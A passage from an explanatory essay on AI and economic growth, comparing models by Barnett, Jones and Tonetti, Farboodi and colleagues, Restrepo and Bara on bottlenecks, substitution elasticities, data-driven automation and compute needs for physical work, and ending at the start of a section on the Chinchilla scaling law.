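Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that bottlenecks tend to be serious or mild together. AI systems that are better at solving problems in general will get around each shortage more easily, so evidence that one bottleneck is mild is a reason to worry less about the others. They judge it "unlikely" that land, energy or physical capital would prevent growth of 30 per cent a year. However, they leave open what robots with enough motor control for most physical work would cost, and they count the difficulty of automating physical tasks among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth.

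### Moving to activities that need less of the scarce input

An economy short of robots could also produce more goods and services that need few of them. Barnett develops this idea furthest. He had GPT-4o classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do about 34 per cent of them remotely. AI systems in data centres could eventually supply 100 to 1,000 times as much of this work. If remote work substitutes well for in-person work, output would rise enormously even while robots still performed poorly.

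Barnett's main evidence is the Covid-19 pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers moved to remote work in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett thinks the millions who left the labour force could account for much of that fall, and he infers that σ is well above one. A CES formula fitted to the data gives 12.9, which he says to take with "a huge grain of salt". He also uses skilled and unskilled labour as a proxy for remote and in-person work. A review of 682 estimates for that pair found that most were between 1 and 3, and that the elasticity was about 4 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish low estimates.

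With σ = 10, which Barnett considers more realistic than a low value, US output grows more than tenfold. In his pessimistic case, σ = 0.5, a common assumption for food and other goods, output still roughly doubles. Much of that doubling comes from people changing jobs. If the displaced remote workers stayed idle, unlimited remote work would raise output by only about 50 per cent. If half of them took in-person jobs, as Epoch AI assumes, the gain would be about 90 per cent, assuming that remote work's share of workers equals its share of tasks.

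The main objection to the high σ is that the jobs that went remote during the pandemic were the easiest to move. Office staff could work from home, but most nurses and warehouse workers could not. A single elasticity between remote and in-person work can therefore obscure the fact that a task within the in-person group is essential.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 25 do desk work at home, 25 do the same work in an office and 50 do hands-on work. Home and office desk work are perfect substitutes. Total desk work combines with hands-on work with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights. When a pandemic sends the office staff home, in-person work falls by a third and output doesn't change. An economist who saw only the totals for remote and in-person work could conclude that one replaces the other one for one, and would forecast that a thousandfold increase in remote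 work raises output 500-fold. Output would only double, because the amount of hands-on work hasn't changed.

Barnett's essay doesn't address this objection, but it answers a related one, that the pandemic may have done little damage because people could already do most tasks remotely, and not because σ is high. Barnett replies that AI could then take over a larger share of the economy, so the effect would still be very large. That is true, but the two explanations imply very different amounts of growth. If σ is 0.5 and people can do half of all tasks remotely, unlimited remote work doubles output. A tenfold rise would require a remote share of 90 per cent, unless displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks.

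Moving those workers is the more effective answer to the hidden task. In the example, output triples if half of the 50 desk workers switch to hands-on work and quadruples if all of them do. Erdil and Besiroglu give a general formula. Suppose AI supplies unlimited work on every task except a fraction f, and all the workers move to the tasks that are left. With σ below one, output rises by a factor of:

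(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do all but a tenth of tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises 100-fold, partly because each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. People can move to those tasks by retraining, but surplus chips can't take up hands-on work in the same way. The calculation is therefore less informative about an economy that has run short of robots and has no spare workers.

### Robots and factories

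In 2026 several writers applied this reasoning to physical industry. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do all human cognitive work could also operate robots, because remote jobs already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. If that is right, compute used to develop general ability would replace many of the recordings that today's robots need for each task.

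Binder also expects good control to make up for crude hardware. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Factories could also avoid much of the need for dexterity. Engineers designed today's production around workers with hands, but a machine doesn't have to grip a drill if the drill is mounted on its arm. Changes like these are new methods in Davidson's sense, and the prostheses are evidence that intelligence can partly substitute for the quality of a robot's hand.

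People could fill some of the remaining gaps. Binder calculates that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives the same result at σ = 0, the least favourable case. In the January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill begin their account of rapid industrial growth with a phase in which AI directs human workers. Compute would then raise the output of existing workers and machines before robots became plentiful.

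Binder thinks the economy would also shift towards machinery, materials and energy. Jobs such as babysitting might resist automation, but they wouldn't slow this growth because factories don't need them. This shift reduces the need for services but not for equipment. Better control can make a simple robot arm as useful as a sophisticated one, but the economy Binder describes would still have to build tens of millions of robots, along with factories and power plants.

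## The case that the slowest input sets the pace

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and the long-run rate barely changed as Americans adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. The Stanford economist Charles Jones sees this record as a reason for caution about any one technology. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he says AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era and could well raise growth, but he expects the remaining bottlenecks to delay most of the gains. In his slides for the essay, he also raises a gloomier possibility, that growth would have slowed without great inventions and AI is merely the next one.

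Jones builds on Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The launch would have failed even if every other part had been perfect. The same logic applies to the tasks within a job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists, on higher pay. Jones's explanation is that they do more than read scans. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and that slow organisational and political change can also hold back growth across the economy.

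### A model in which every task is essential

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti turn this idea into a growth model. It has a fixed list of tasks, which a CES formula combines into output with σ = 0.3. Machinery or people can do each task, and within a task they are perfect substitutes:

X_i = b_i M_i + h_i L_i

Here X_i is the amount of task i, M_i and L_i are the machinery and labour assigned to it, and b_i and h_i are their productivities. Machinery includes chips as well as robots, so M combines the C and K of earlier sections.

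Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below one, and they treat those estimates as an upper limit. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them new tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

A firm uses whichever input does the task at lower cost. If a packer costs $30 an hour and packs 120 boxes in that time, each box costs 25 cents. A robot that costs $20 an hour reaches the same cost per box once it can pack 80 boxes an hour, and it then takes over. The switch saves nothing at first, but the firm gains later because the robot keeps improving while the packer mostly doesn't.

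Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By these estimates, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Combining that rate with official statistics, they infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that pace, the robot's cost per box falls to half the packer's in about 19 years.

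They also estimate that if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines on the old tasks would have added little, because people would still have been doing the rest.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true automation rate is half as high, the lower limit on the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

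### What free software or free thinking would add

Suppose AI makes some of the tasks free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Call the amount of these tasks X_F and the amount of all the others X_R, with weights a_F and a_R:

Y^ρ = a_F X_F^ρ + a_R X_R^ρ

If each task earns its marginal product, the other tasks' share of costs is a_R (X_R/Y)^ρ. This share is also 1 − s, where s is the cost share of the tasks about to become free. Because ρ is negative, X_F^ρ shrinks to zero as X_F grows without limit, so the new level of output is a_R^(1/ρ) × X_R. Dividing by the old level gives (1 − s)^(1/ρ), or:

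Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the ceiling from the earlier sections, but calculating it requires only σ and a cost share that statisticians already measure. When the cost share s is small, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ), which is s when σ = 0.5.

| Tasks that become free | Cost share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
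| All cognitive work | 33% | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make the country about 2 per cent richer at σ = 0.5. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti assume that labour receives two-thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely at a computer. They give the gain from an infinite supply of such work as 18 per cent at σ = 0.3, but their formula gives 19. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay also gives a gain of 19 per cent, but there AI replaces half of all inputs, which implies a σ of 0.2.

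The formula assumes that the people AI replaces, who earn half of all pay in the cognitive example, stay idle. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by 48 per cent at σ = 0.3 and double at σ = 0.5. Many would be worse at the new work, so the true gain probably lies between the formula's result and these figures, which is still modest for an unlimited supply of cognitive work.

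### A robot economy with free digital tasks

The same formula applies to an economy in which robots do the physical work. Its digital tasks include recognising objects, planning movements and scheduling deliveries, and its physical tasks include lifting, machining and generating electricity. A grocery firm that pays people to steer its robots remotely might spend half its budget on digital tasks, while a firm with good software might spend a fifth.

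If the digital tasks become free, the firm can also spend the money it saves on more robots. If it can buy them at today's price, the physical tasks expand by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)), the same formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use for displaced workers. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

| Digital tasks' share of costs | Same robots, σ = 0.3 | Same robots, σ = 0.5 | Savings buy robots, σ = 0.3 | Savings buy robots, σ = 0.5 |
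|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 1.99 | 5.00 | 9.97 | 25.0 |

At σ = 0.3, the firm that already has good software gains only 10 per cent if it keeps the same robots. It gains more if it can buy more robots, but most of the extra output then comes from the robots. A single firm can order them within months. If every firm orders them at once, the higher demand mostly raises prices until robot makers build new factories.

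The gain from making digital tasks free also depends on when someone calculates it. As software improves, its share of costs falls, so the same formula gives a smaller gain. The gain is large only while steering robots is still expensive.

### Growth while automation continues

In practice, firms will keep automating tasks, so Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which people do fewer tasks over time. Output funds research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Firms then automate more tasks, which raises output and continues the cycle, though the weak links slow it.

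Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In the first, machines throughout the economy improve at the rate they have across US private business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, they improve at the rate they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. In both, people get better at their tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by judgement. For each set, they consider three possibilities for the tasks that are hardest to automate.

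| Tasks left for people in the long run | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| None | Growth explodes, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite output before 2060 |
| A share that shrinks towards zero | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite output before 2060 |
| 3 per cent | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year |

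In the private-business run, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been at constant growth. All three assumptions about the last tasks give almost the same path for 75 years, so nobody could tell from the growth figures which one was true. In the computer-industry run, growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040.

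The numbers have changed from version to version. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gain in 2060 at 19 per cent. They estimated then that machines improve at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, compared with 3 in March. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts infinite income about two centuries away if machines eventually do everything. By May, Jones was presenting a computer-industry run, renamed "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 instead of 10. In every version, the private-business run accelerates slowly.

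Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may cause AI's harms to arrive before its benefits, because damaging a single link can do great harm. An AI that is superhuman at programming can't transform the economy on its own, but someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### Why the last human tasks matter so much

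If machines do their tasks in unlimited amounts and people share the remaining tasks equally, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that, at σ = 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold each time the number of human tasks halves. If machines take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, each halving takes about 41 years and output grows by 2.4 per cent a year. At the computer industry's rate of about 4 per cent, a halving takes 17 years and output grows by 5.7 per cent a year.

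Rapid automation can produce rapid growth even at a low σ, as long as there are still human tasks to automate. If automation stops with 3 per cent of tasks left to people, no more workers are freed to help with those tasks, and output can grow only as fast as people get better at them. Once people have no tasks left, labour no longer limits output. The economy can then use output to build machines that make more output, and because the machines also keep improving, the growth rate keeps rising.

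When the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the outcome depends on the strength of the cycle between output and ideas. Jones and Tonetti measure this strength with a number, Φ. In the long run, growth of 1 per cent in total output leads to enough new ideas and automation for output per person to grow by Φ per cent. If Φ is below one, the cycle settles at a steady rate, and if it is above one, growth explodes. They also give an approximation:

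Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people, and 3 is the initial growth of total output, including population growth. In the full model, Φ is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry.

The private-business economy is therefore very close to the boundary. With its other numbers unchanged, the approximation reaches one when σ rises from 0.30 to 0.32 or x rises from 1.7 to 1.75, and no one can estimate either quantity that precisely.

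However, crossing the boundary changes little for a long time. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the years until output becomes infinite, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth). For the computer industry, the formula gives 23 years, but in the full simulation output becomes infinite after about 40. If σ were 0.5 in the private-business economy, Φ would be 1.3 and the formula would give about 167 years. Over the next few decades, the speed of automation matters far more than whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5.

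### Replies from critics

Coey observes that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that an economist could have assembled its parts ten years ago. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines on every task, so AI research can't speed up AI research in particular. Coey also doubts that the research process would stay the same, since AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work.

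The second objection can be tested in the model. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, so that in the long run 1 per cent more output yields only a third of a per cent more ideas. If AI raised that to half a per cent, Φ in the private-business economy would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode instead of settling at a steady rate. But by the rough formula, the wait for rapid growth would still be more than a century. Better research doesn't bring rapid growth soon unless it also speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks. Coey's proposal that inventors would concentrate on those tasks is therefore the stronger objection to the forecast.

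Coey suggests two further changes. One is to add digital workers, which firms could accumulate separately from other machinery. They would help with bottlenecks such as negotiation but would need robot bodies to help with physical ones. The other is to let people and machines do a task together. In the model, a better computer doesn't make anyone better at a task that people do without one. An electrician with an AI assistant may well rewire a house faster, even though someone still has to pull the cables. If so, 0.5 per cent a year is too low a rate for human improvement.

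The fixed list of tasks is harder to judge. Jones and Tonetti use it because, when every task is essential, adding a new one could lower output. They count inventions as new ways of doing old tasks, so hand tools, an ox-drawn plough and a GPS-guided tractor are all ways to till soil. This allows for more innovation than critics sometimes suggest, but the economy still can't drop a task. The blogger Bayesian Investor objects that some of the tasks may not be needed for growth at all. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. A company expanding its robot factories needs none of these. Total GDP could still grow slowly if people spent most of their income on such services, even while the production of machines and energy grew quickly.

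Bayesian Investor also rejects the historical automation rate as a guide to future automation. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI had much effect on them. Today's AI systems also transfer what they learn from one task to another, unlike earlier machines, which each did one job. As evidence, the blogger cites measurements by METR, an evaluation organisation, showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and expects a similar trend in physical work. The blogger expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by about 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

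Progress on cognitive tasks has clearly been much faster than 1.7 per cent a year, so the private-business run is probably too slow for that part of the economy. Faster progress on physical work is less certain. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the 2005 driverless-vehicle race held by DARPA, a US military research agency. Cars are only one kind of robot, and general learning may shorten the process for the next ones. But by the blogger's own account, robots still need more training data, more compute and better hardware, and they will arrive slowly if those inputs do.

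Jones and Tonetti's two runs use the same σ, but speeding up the machines turns 2.5 per cent growth in 2075 into infinite output before 2060. This suggests that the blogger is wrong to attribute the model's slow growth almost entirely to its low elasticity. It is also another reason to focus, as the blogger does, on the automation rate and on when general-purpose robots will arrive.

If general-purpose robots arrive by 2030, the model predicts explosive growth, because human labour is its only permanently slow input and machinery accumulates whenever the economy invests. To apply the weak-links argument to a robot economy, someone has to identify another input that is both essential and slow to expand. Bayesian Investor names energy as one such input, but says that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. That claim is too strong, because the elasticity still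 determines how far output can rise before energy limits it. Suppose energy makes up 5 per cent of costs and everything else becomes free. With the same power plants, output could rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 and 20-fold at σ = 0.5. After that, it could grow only as fast as the energy supply.

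## The case that complements can still produce explosive growth

If machines can learn every human task and factories can build more machines, no input has to stay scarce. Growth could then explode even though the inputs are strong complements at every moment.

*Data-Driven Automation*, a growth model by the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, develops this argument in the most detail. Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth if machines eventually do everything, but they take the speed of automation from the historical record. In the MIT model, the speed of automation depends on how fast the economy collects data.

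### How work produces the data that automate it

As in Jones and Tonetti's model, output combines a fixed range of tasks with one elasticity, σ, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever are cheaper. Capital again covers both robots and computing. The productivity of capital in task i is:

b_i = e_i × D_i^η

Here D_i is the data on that task and e_i measures how much machines get out of that data. The exponent η lies between zero and one, so each additional recording helps less than the one before. In the model's simulations η is 0.2, so doubling the data raises productivity by 15 per cent, and doubling productivity requires 32 times as much data.

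The data come from doing the task, so people who pack crates train the robots that may replace them.

Farboodi and colleagues base the formula on experiments with language models, whose prediction errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. To get from errors to output, they assume that productivity is the reciprocal of the error, perhaps raised to some power, and they call this "substantial". This assumption is less natural for robots. A robot that drops 1 per cent of its eggs instead of 2 per cent doesn't pack twice as many boxes, although it may need a human helper only half as often.

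Machines can't yet do some tasks at all, so nobody can collect data on those tasks by using machines. Companies instead pay people to produce training data, a phase the three economists expect to be temporary. They also sketch a variant in which machines need a minimum amount of data before they produce anything. With η = 0.2, a hurdle twice as high takes 32 times as much data to clear, so this phase could last a long time for the hardest physical tasks.

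### Why complementarity spreads automation

Suppose robots pack both tins and soft fruit, but the firm has ten times as many recordings of tins. With η = 0.2, its robots are 58 per cent more productive with tins. The firm assigns more robots to fruit, where they are slower, if customers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions, but more to tins if customers readily substitute tins for fruit. In the model, the ratio of capital used for tins to capital used for fruit is the productivity ratio to the power σ − 1, and the corresponding output ratio is the productivity ratio to the power σ.

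| σ | Robots on tins, relative to fruit | Tins packed, relative to fruit | The tenfold gap in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 1.26 | narrows |
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | narrows |
| 5 | 6.3 | 10 | stays the same |
| 6 | 10 | 15.8 | widens |

New recordings arrive in proportion to output. At σ = 0.5, the firm collects only 26 per cent more new recordings of tins than of fruit, so the tenfold gap in recordings shrinks. At σ = 5, it collects exactly ten times as many, so the gap persists. Above 5, so many robots go to the task with more data that the gap grows.

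The general threshold is σ = 1/η. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines eventually do every task if σ is at or below this threshold. If σ is above it and machines learn some tasks sufficiently better than others, capital concentrates on those tasks and people keep a share of the work for ever. Because η is less than one, the threshold is above one, so gross complements always meet the condition for full automation. Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 is far below the threshold of 5.

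The threshold changes if data from one task help with others. When data from each task can help with every other task, directly or through a chain of related tasks, machines eventually do every task, whatever the value of σ.

Coey argued that inventors would concentrate on the bottleneck tasks. In this model, firms strengthen those tasks without inventors, because they need the output. The model also shows how progress in software could help automate other tasks. Suppose machines already do a core of tasks such as programming, while people do the rest. Firms start using machines for the remaining tasks once the machines' productivity there passes a threshold proportional to productivity in the core raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. At σ = 0.5, doubling the core's productivity halves the threshold. At σ = 2, it raises the threshold by 41 per cent, because the core can put the capital to better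 use. Farboodi and colleagues warn that strong feedback within the core can delay automation elsewhere, but their formula implies this only when tasks are gross substitutes.

Firms still invest too little in data-poor tasks. A firm that packs fruit creates recordings that help every other fruit packer, but in the model it earns nothing from them. A planner would therefore start by moving even more capital to data-poor tasks, which speeds up automation in the model's simulations.

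Workers don't share in the long-run gains. Better machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but people also crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. In the long run the two effects cancel and wages stop growing.

### Automation slows down if the stock of machines is fixed

Full automation could still take an extremely long time. Suppose the economy has a fixed stock of machines, and let f be the fraction of tasks that people still do. Once f is small, it is roughly inversely proportional to D^η, where D is the data on the next task in line for automation. At η = 0.2, halving f therefore takes 32 times as much data. When people crowd into half as many tasks, they do each one twice as often and produce data on it twice as fast, so the 32-fold increase takes about 16 times as long. In general, f falls as a power of time, t:

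f ∝ t^(−η/(1 − η))

If people do 10 per cent of tasks after 20 years, they still do 5 per cent after 320 years. With η = 0.5, their share would fall to 5 per cent after 40 years.

Automation starts out at a roughly steady pace because the economy begins with a stock of data. In one of the model's simulations, the slowdown begins only when machines do about 95 per cent of tasks. Automation eventually becomes slower than in Jones and Tonetti's model, where each halving takes the same number of years. When tasks are complements, sharing data between them hardly helps, because the data are already spread fairly evenly. Sharing speeds up automation once but doesn't change the long-run pattern.

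### What changes when the economy builds more machines

More machines reduce f even without new data, because machines become cheaper to use. When people have few tasks left, doubling the number of machines roughly halves f. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite at a finite date if the economy also invests part of its output in new machines.

Their proof starts from the fact that people always produce something, so data accumulate even if the machines are poor. Eventually each machine is productive enough to pay for its own wear and tear with output to spare, and the stock of machines grows. The economy builds up data and machines from the same output, so K eventually stays above some fixed multiple of D, written ωD. Machines alone then produce at least D^η × ωD, and every unit of output adds a unit of data:

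dD/dt ≥ ωD^(1 + η)

Because the exponent is above one, the percentage growth rate of the data rises as the data accumulate. Output is Y = AK, and A rises with cumulative output. The mechanism is the same as in the earlier example where data raised the productivity of compute and equipment, except that machines now also have to take over people's work.

The elasticity doesn't appear in this inequality. At any given level of automation, capital and labour can be strong complements, which puts a ceiling on output. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with σ = 0.5, the ceiling is four times the output of an economy without machines when people do half the tasks, and 10,000 times when they do a hundredth of them. Either ceiling would limit growth if automation stopped there, but in this model automation continues and the ceiling keeps rising.

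The result also holds if households choose how much to save. As the explosion approaches, they save a share 1/((1 + η)θ) of output, where θ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With η = 0.2 and θ = 2, that is 42 per cent.

As in the earlier example, the explosion may be a long way off, and an economy that satisfies every condition of the proof could grow at ordinary rates for several generations first. With η at 0.2 and machines doing nearly all the work, output would take about 17 more years to become infinite if both stocks initially grew by 30 per cent a year, and about 167 years if they initially grew by 3 per cent.

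### Tasks that machines can't learn and data that expire

Farboodi and colleagues prove the explosion for symmetric tasks, all of which machines learn equally well. They think this simplification has little effect on the result. That is plausible if machines only learn some tasks more slowly than others, but the assumption also rules out tasks that machines can't learn from any amount of data. If 1 per cent of tasks were impossible for machines to learn, output would again have a ceiling, at 10,000 times the output of an economy without machines when σ is 0.5 and about 720 times when σ is 0.3. Growth could still be fast for a very long time before output reached ceilings that high.

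The model also assumes that data keep their value forever. A grocery firm's recordings may lose value when suppliers change their packaging. If all data lost value at a constant rate, an economy with low output might collect new recordings only as fast as the old ones expired. Its machines might then never become productive enough to offset their own depreciation. An economy that had already passed that point could still grow explosively, because its output would grow faster than its data lost value.

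As in the earlier example, growth would become steady if the productivity of machines stopped rising, though the economy could still automate every task by building enough machines.

### Robots that help make robots

In the MIT model, a unit of output can become a new machine without further work. Trammell and Korinek relax this assumption in their version of Mookherjee and Ray's model, where making robots takes both machinery and labour. In the earlier example, a year of human work in the robot factory yielded three robot-years. Robots could sustain growth by themselves only if each did more than a third of a person's work in the factory.

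Learning could take an economy past that threshold. Suppose robots can at first replace only a quarter of a person in the factory. To cross the threshold, they need to become a third more productive, which takes about 4.2 times as much data at η = 0.2. The economy would then switch from a fixed ceiling to lasting growth, even though σ stayed below one.

Trammell and Korinek show that the factory should keep only some of the robots it makes, adding them to its own workforce until one more raises production by exactly one robot. Beyond that point, it would use up more robots than it gained. As machinery accumulates, the economy comes to assign constant fractions of its robots and machinery to robot-making, and output grows at a constant rate proportional to the saving rate. Cheaper robots raise this rate only up to a limit, because robots also need other machinery.

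If robots can reproduce themselves, labour's share of income falls towards zero. If they cannot, human work is the scarce input and eventually earns almost all income. Self-reproduction alone produces steady growth, and explosive growth also requires the robots to keep improving.

### Land, ore and construction time

If production needs land or ore in fixed supply, doubling the machines no longer doubles output, so Y = AK no longer holds. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between the fixed resource and the other inputs.

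Trammell and Korinek analyse an economy with learning by doing in which this elasticity is one. If productivity equals D^η, as in the MIT model, their condition for infinite output at a finite date is that capital's cost share exceeds 1/(1 + η), or 83 per cent at η = 0.2. A fixed resource with a cost share of 10 per cent would therefore delay the explosion, while a share of 20 per cent would prevent it and growth would gradually slow down.

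Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general test for this kind of feedback. Technology accelerates by itself if raising its level by 1 per cent speeds up further improvement by more than 1 per cent. They apply the test to AI research, but it works for data too. Without a fixed resource, 1 per cent more data and machines speed up data collection by 1 + η per cent. With a fixed resource, they speed it up by 1 + η times the cost share of all other inputs.

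Cunningham and colleagues note that such a figure can fall as a critical input becomes scarce. When σ is below one, it must fall, because the scarce resource takes a growing share of spending. Suppose ore makes up 5 per cent of costs, σ is 0.5 and η is 0.2. The figure starts at 1.14, so the growth of data and machines speeds up, and for a while the economy would look as if it were heading for an explosion. Once output has risen 3.3-fold, ore takes 17 per cent of costs and the acceleration ends. Output can eventually approach 20 times its starting level, but ever more slowly.

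The proof assumes that output becomes new machinery immediately. If a robot factory takes even a month to build, the machinery that comes into use this month depends on what the economy produced last month, which was finite. Output then stays finite at every date. Growth could still accelerate without limit, so a construction delay turns a Type II explosion into a Type I explosion. A delay of several years would also slow the acceleration.

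### Work that growth doesn't need

Bayesian Investor objected that Jones and Tonetti's list of essential tasks includes some that may not be necessary for growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) bases its model on the distinction between tasks that are necessary for growth and tasks that aren't. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute.

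Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. All other work is supplementary, meaning that the economy can grow forever with a fixed amount of it while the value of an extra unit stays finite.

The distinction between bottleneck and supplementary tasks differs from the one between complements and substitutes. A task is supplementary if its value hardly depends on the rest of the economy. Live theatre would qualify if each performance added a fixed amount to total output. In a CES economy with σ = 2, output can grow without any increase in a particular task. But if output rises 100-fold while the task stays fixed, an extra unit of that task becomes ten times as valuable, so it still counts as a bottleneck.

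As compute expands in the model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output becomes linear in compute and labour, so compute drives its growth. Wages approach the value of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that "much of today's work may not be essential for future growth". People might therefore keep running kindergartens indefinitely, even though AI could do it, because the compute would be worth more elsewhere.

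The model removes the ceiling on output but doesn't produce explosive growth by itself. If compute doubles every year, output eventually does too, and growth accelerates only if compute growth does. Restrepo also assumes that compute can do physical work and doesn't treat robot bodies as a separate scarce input, which leaves out one of the main possible bottlenecks in a robot economy.

### How much compute physical work might need

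*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model to physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abilities people find effortless, such as grasping and walking, often take far more computation than logic or mathematics. Bara therefore assumes that physical work takes much more compute than cognitive work. If no finite amount of compute can perform some essential physical task, people keep doing it and labour's share of income needn't fall to zero.

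In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of human work takes 10^14 calculations for a cognitive task and 10^21 for a physical one. The economy starts with 10^22 calculations a year, and its workers supply a billion hours a year. Replacing all those hours takes 10^23 calculations a year for cognitive work and 10^30 for physical work. If compute grows by about 22 per cent a year, the economy has enough for the cognitive work after 11.5 years and for the physical work after 92.

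AI compute has grown much faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months in January 2026. Epoch AI has since found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If total compute keeps growing at that rate, the wait for physical work falls from 92 years to about 20, or to about 16 at the earlier rate.

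However, Bara's starting level matters even more than the growth rate. Bara's introduction gives the world's AI capacity as 10^22 calculations per second, but the example uses 10^22 per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the example understates compute by that factor. Its billion hours of labour are also far too few, equal to the work of only about 500,000 full-time workers. The table corrects the compute first and then raises the workforce to 500 million.

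| Version of the example | Compute grows 22% a year | Doubles every 9 months | Doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 92 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| Starting compute corrected | 5.8 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |
| Compute corrected, 500 million workers | 40 years | 8.7 years | 6.8 years |

The amount of compute needed for physical work is also very uncertain. Bara estimates that robots need between 10^15 and 10^18 calculations per second, and the example uses a value near the top of that range. At the low end, an hour of work would take about 280 times less compute than the example assumes. With the larger workforce, the corrected starting level and a nine-month doubling time, this would shorten the wait from 8.7 years to about 2.6.

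Bara's example also assumes an elasticity of one between cognitive and physical work, so output can grow without limit even while people do all the physical tasks. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited cognitive work could at most double output during that period if the people it replaced stayed idle. If those people were half the workforce and all moved to physical work, output could at most quadruple. Even with enough compute to control robots that could replace 500 million workers, the economy would still have to build the robots and collect the data to train them.

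## Can more computation replace training data?

A robot firm with plenty of chips but few recordings to train on needs to know how far extra computation can make up for the missing data. The most detailed measurements of this trade-off come from language models, because researchers have trained hundreds of them on different amounts of text and compared the results.

### The elasticity in the scaling law

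In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and read between 5 and 500 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hoffmann's team summarised the results in a formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they built with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

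L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite training text, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the training text grow, respectively.

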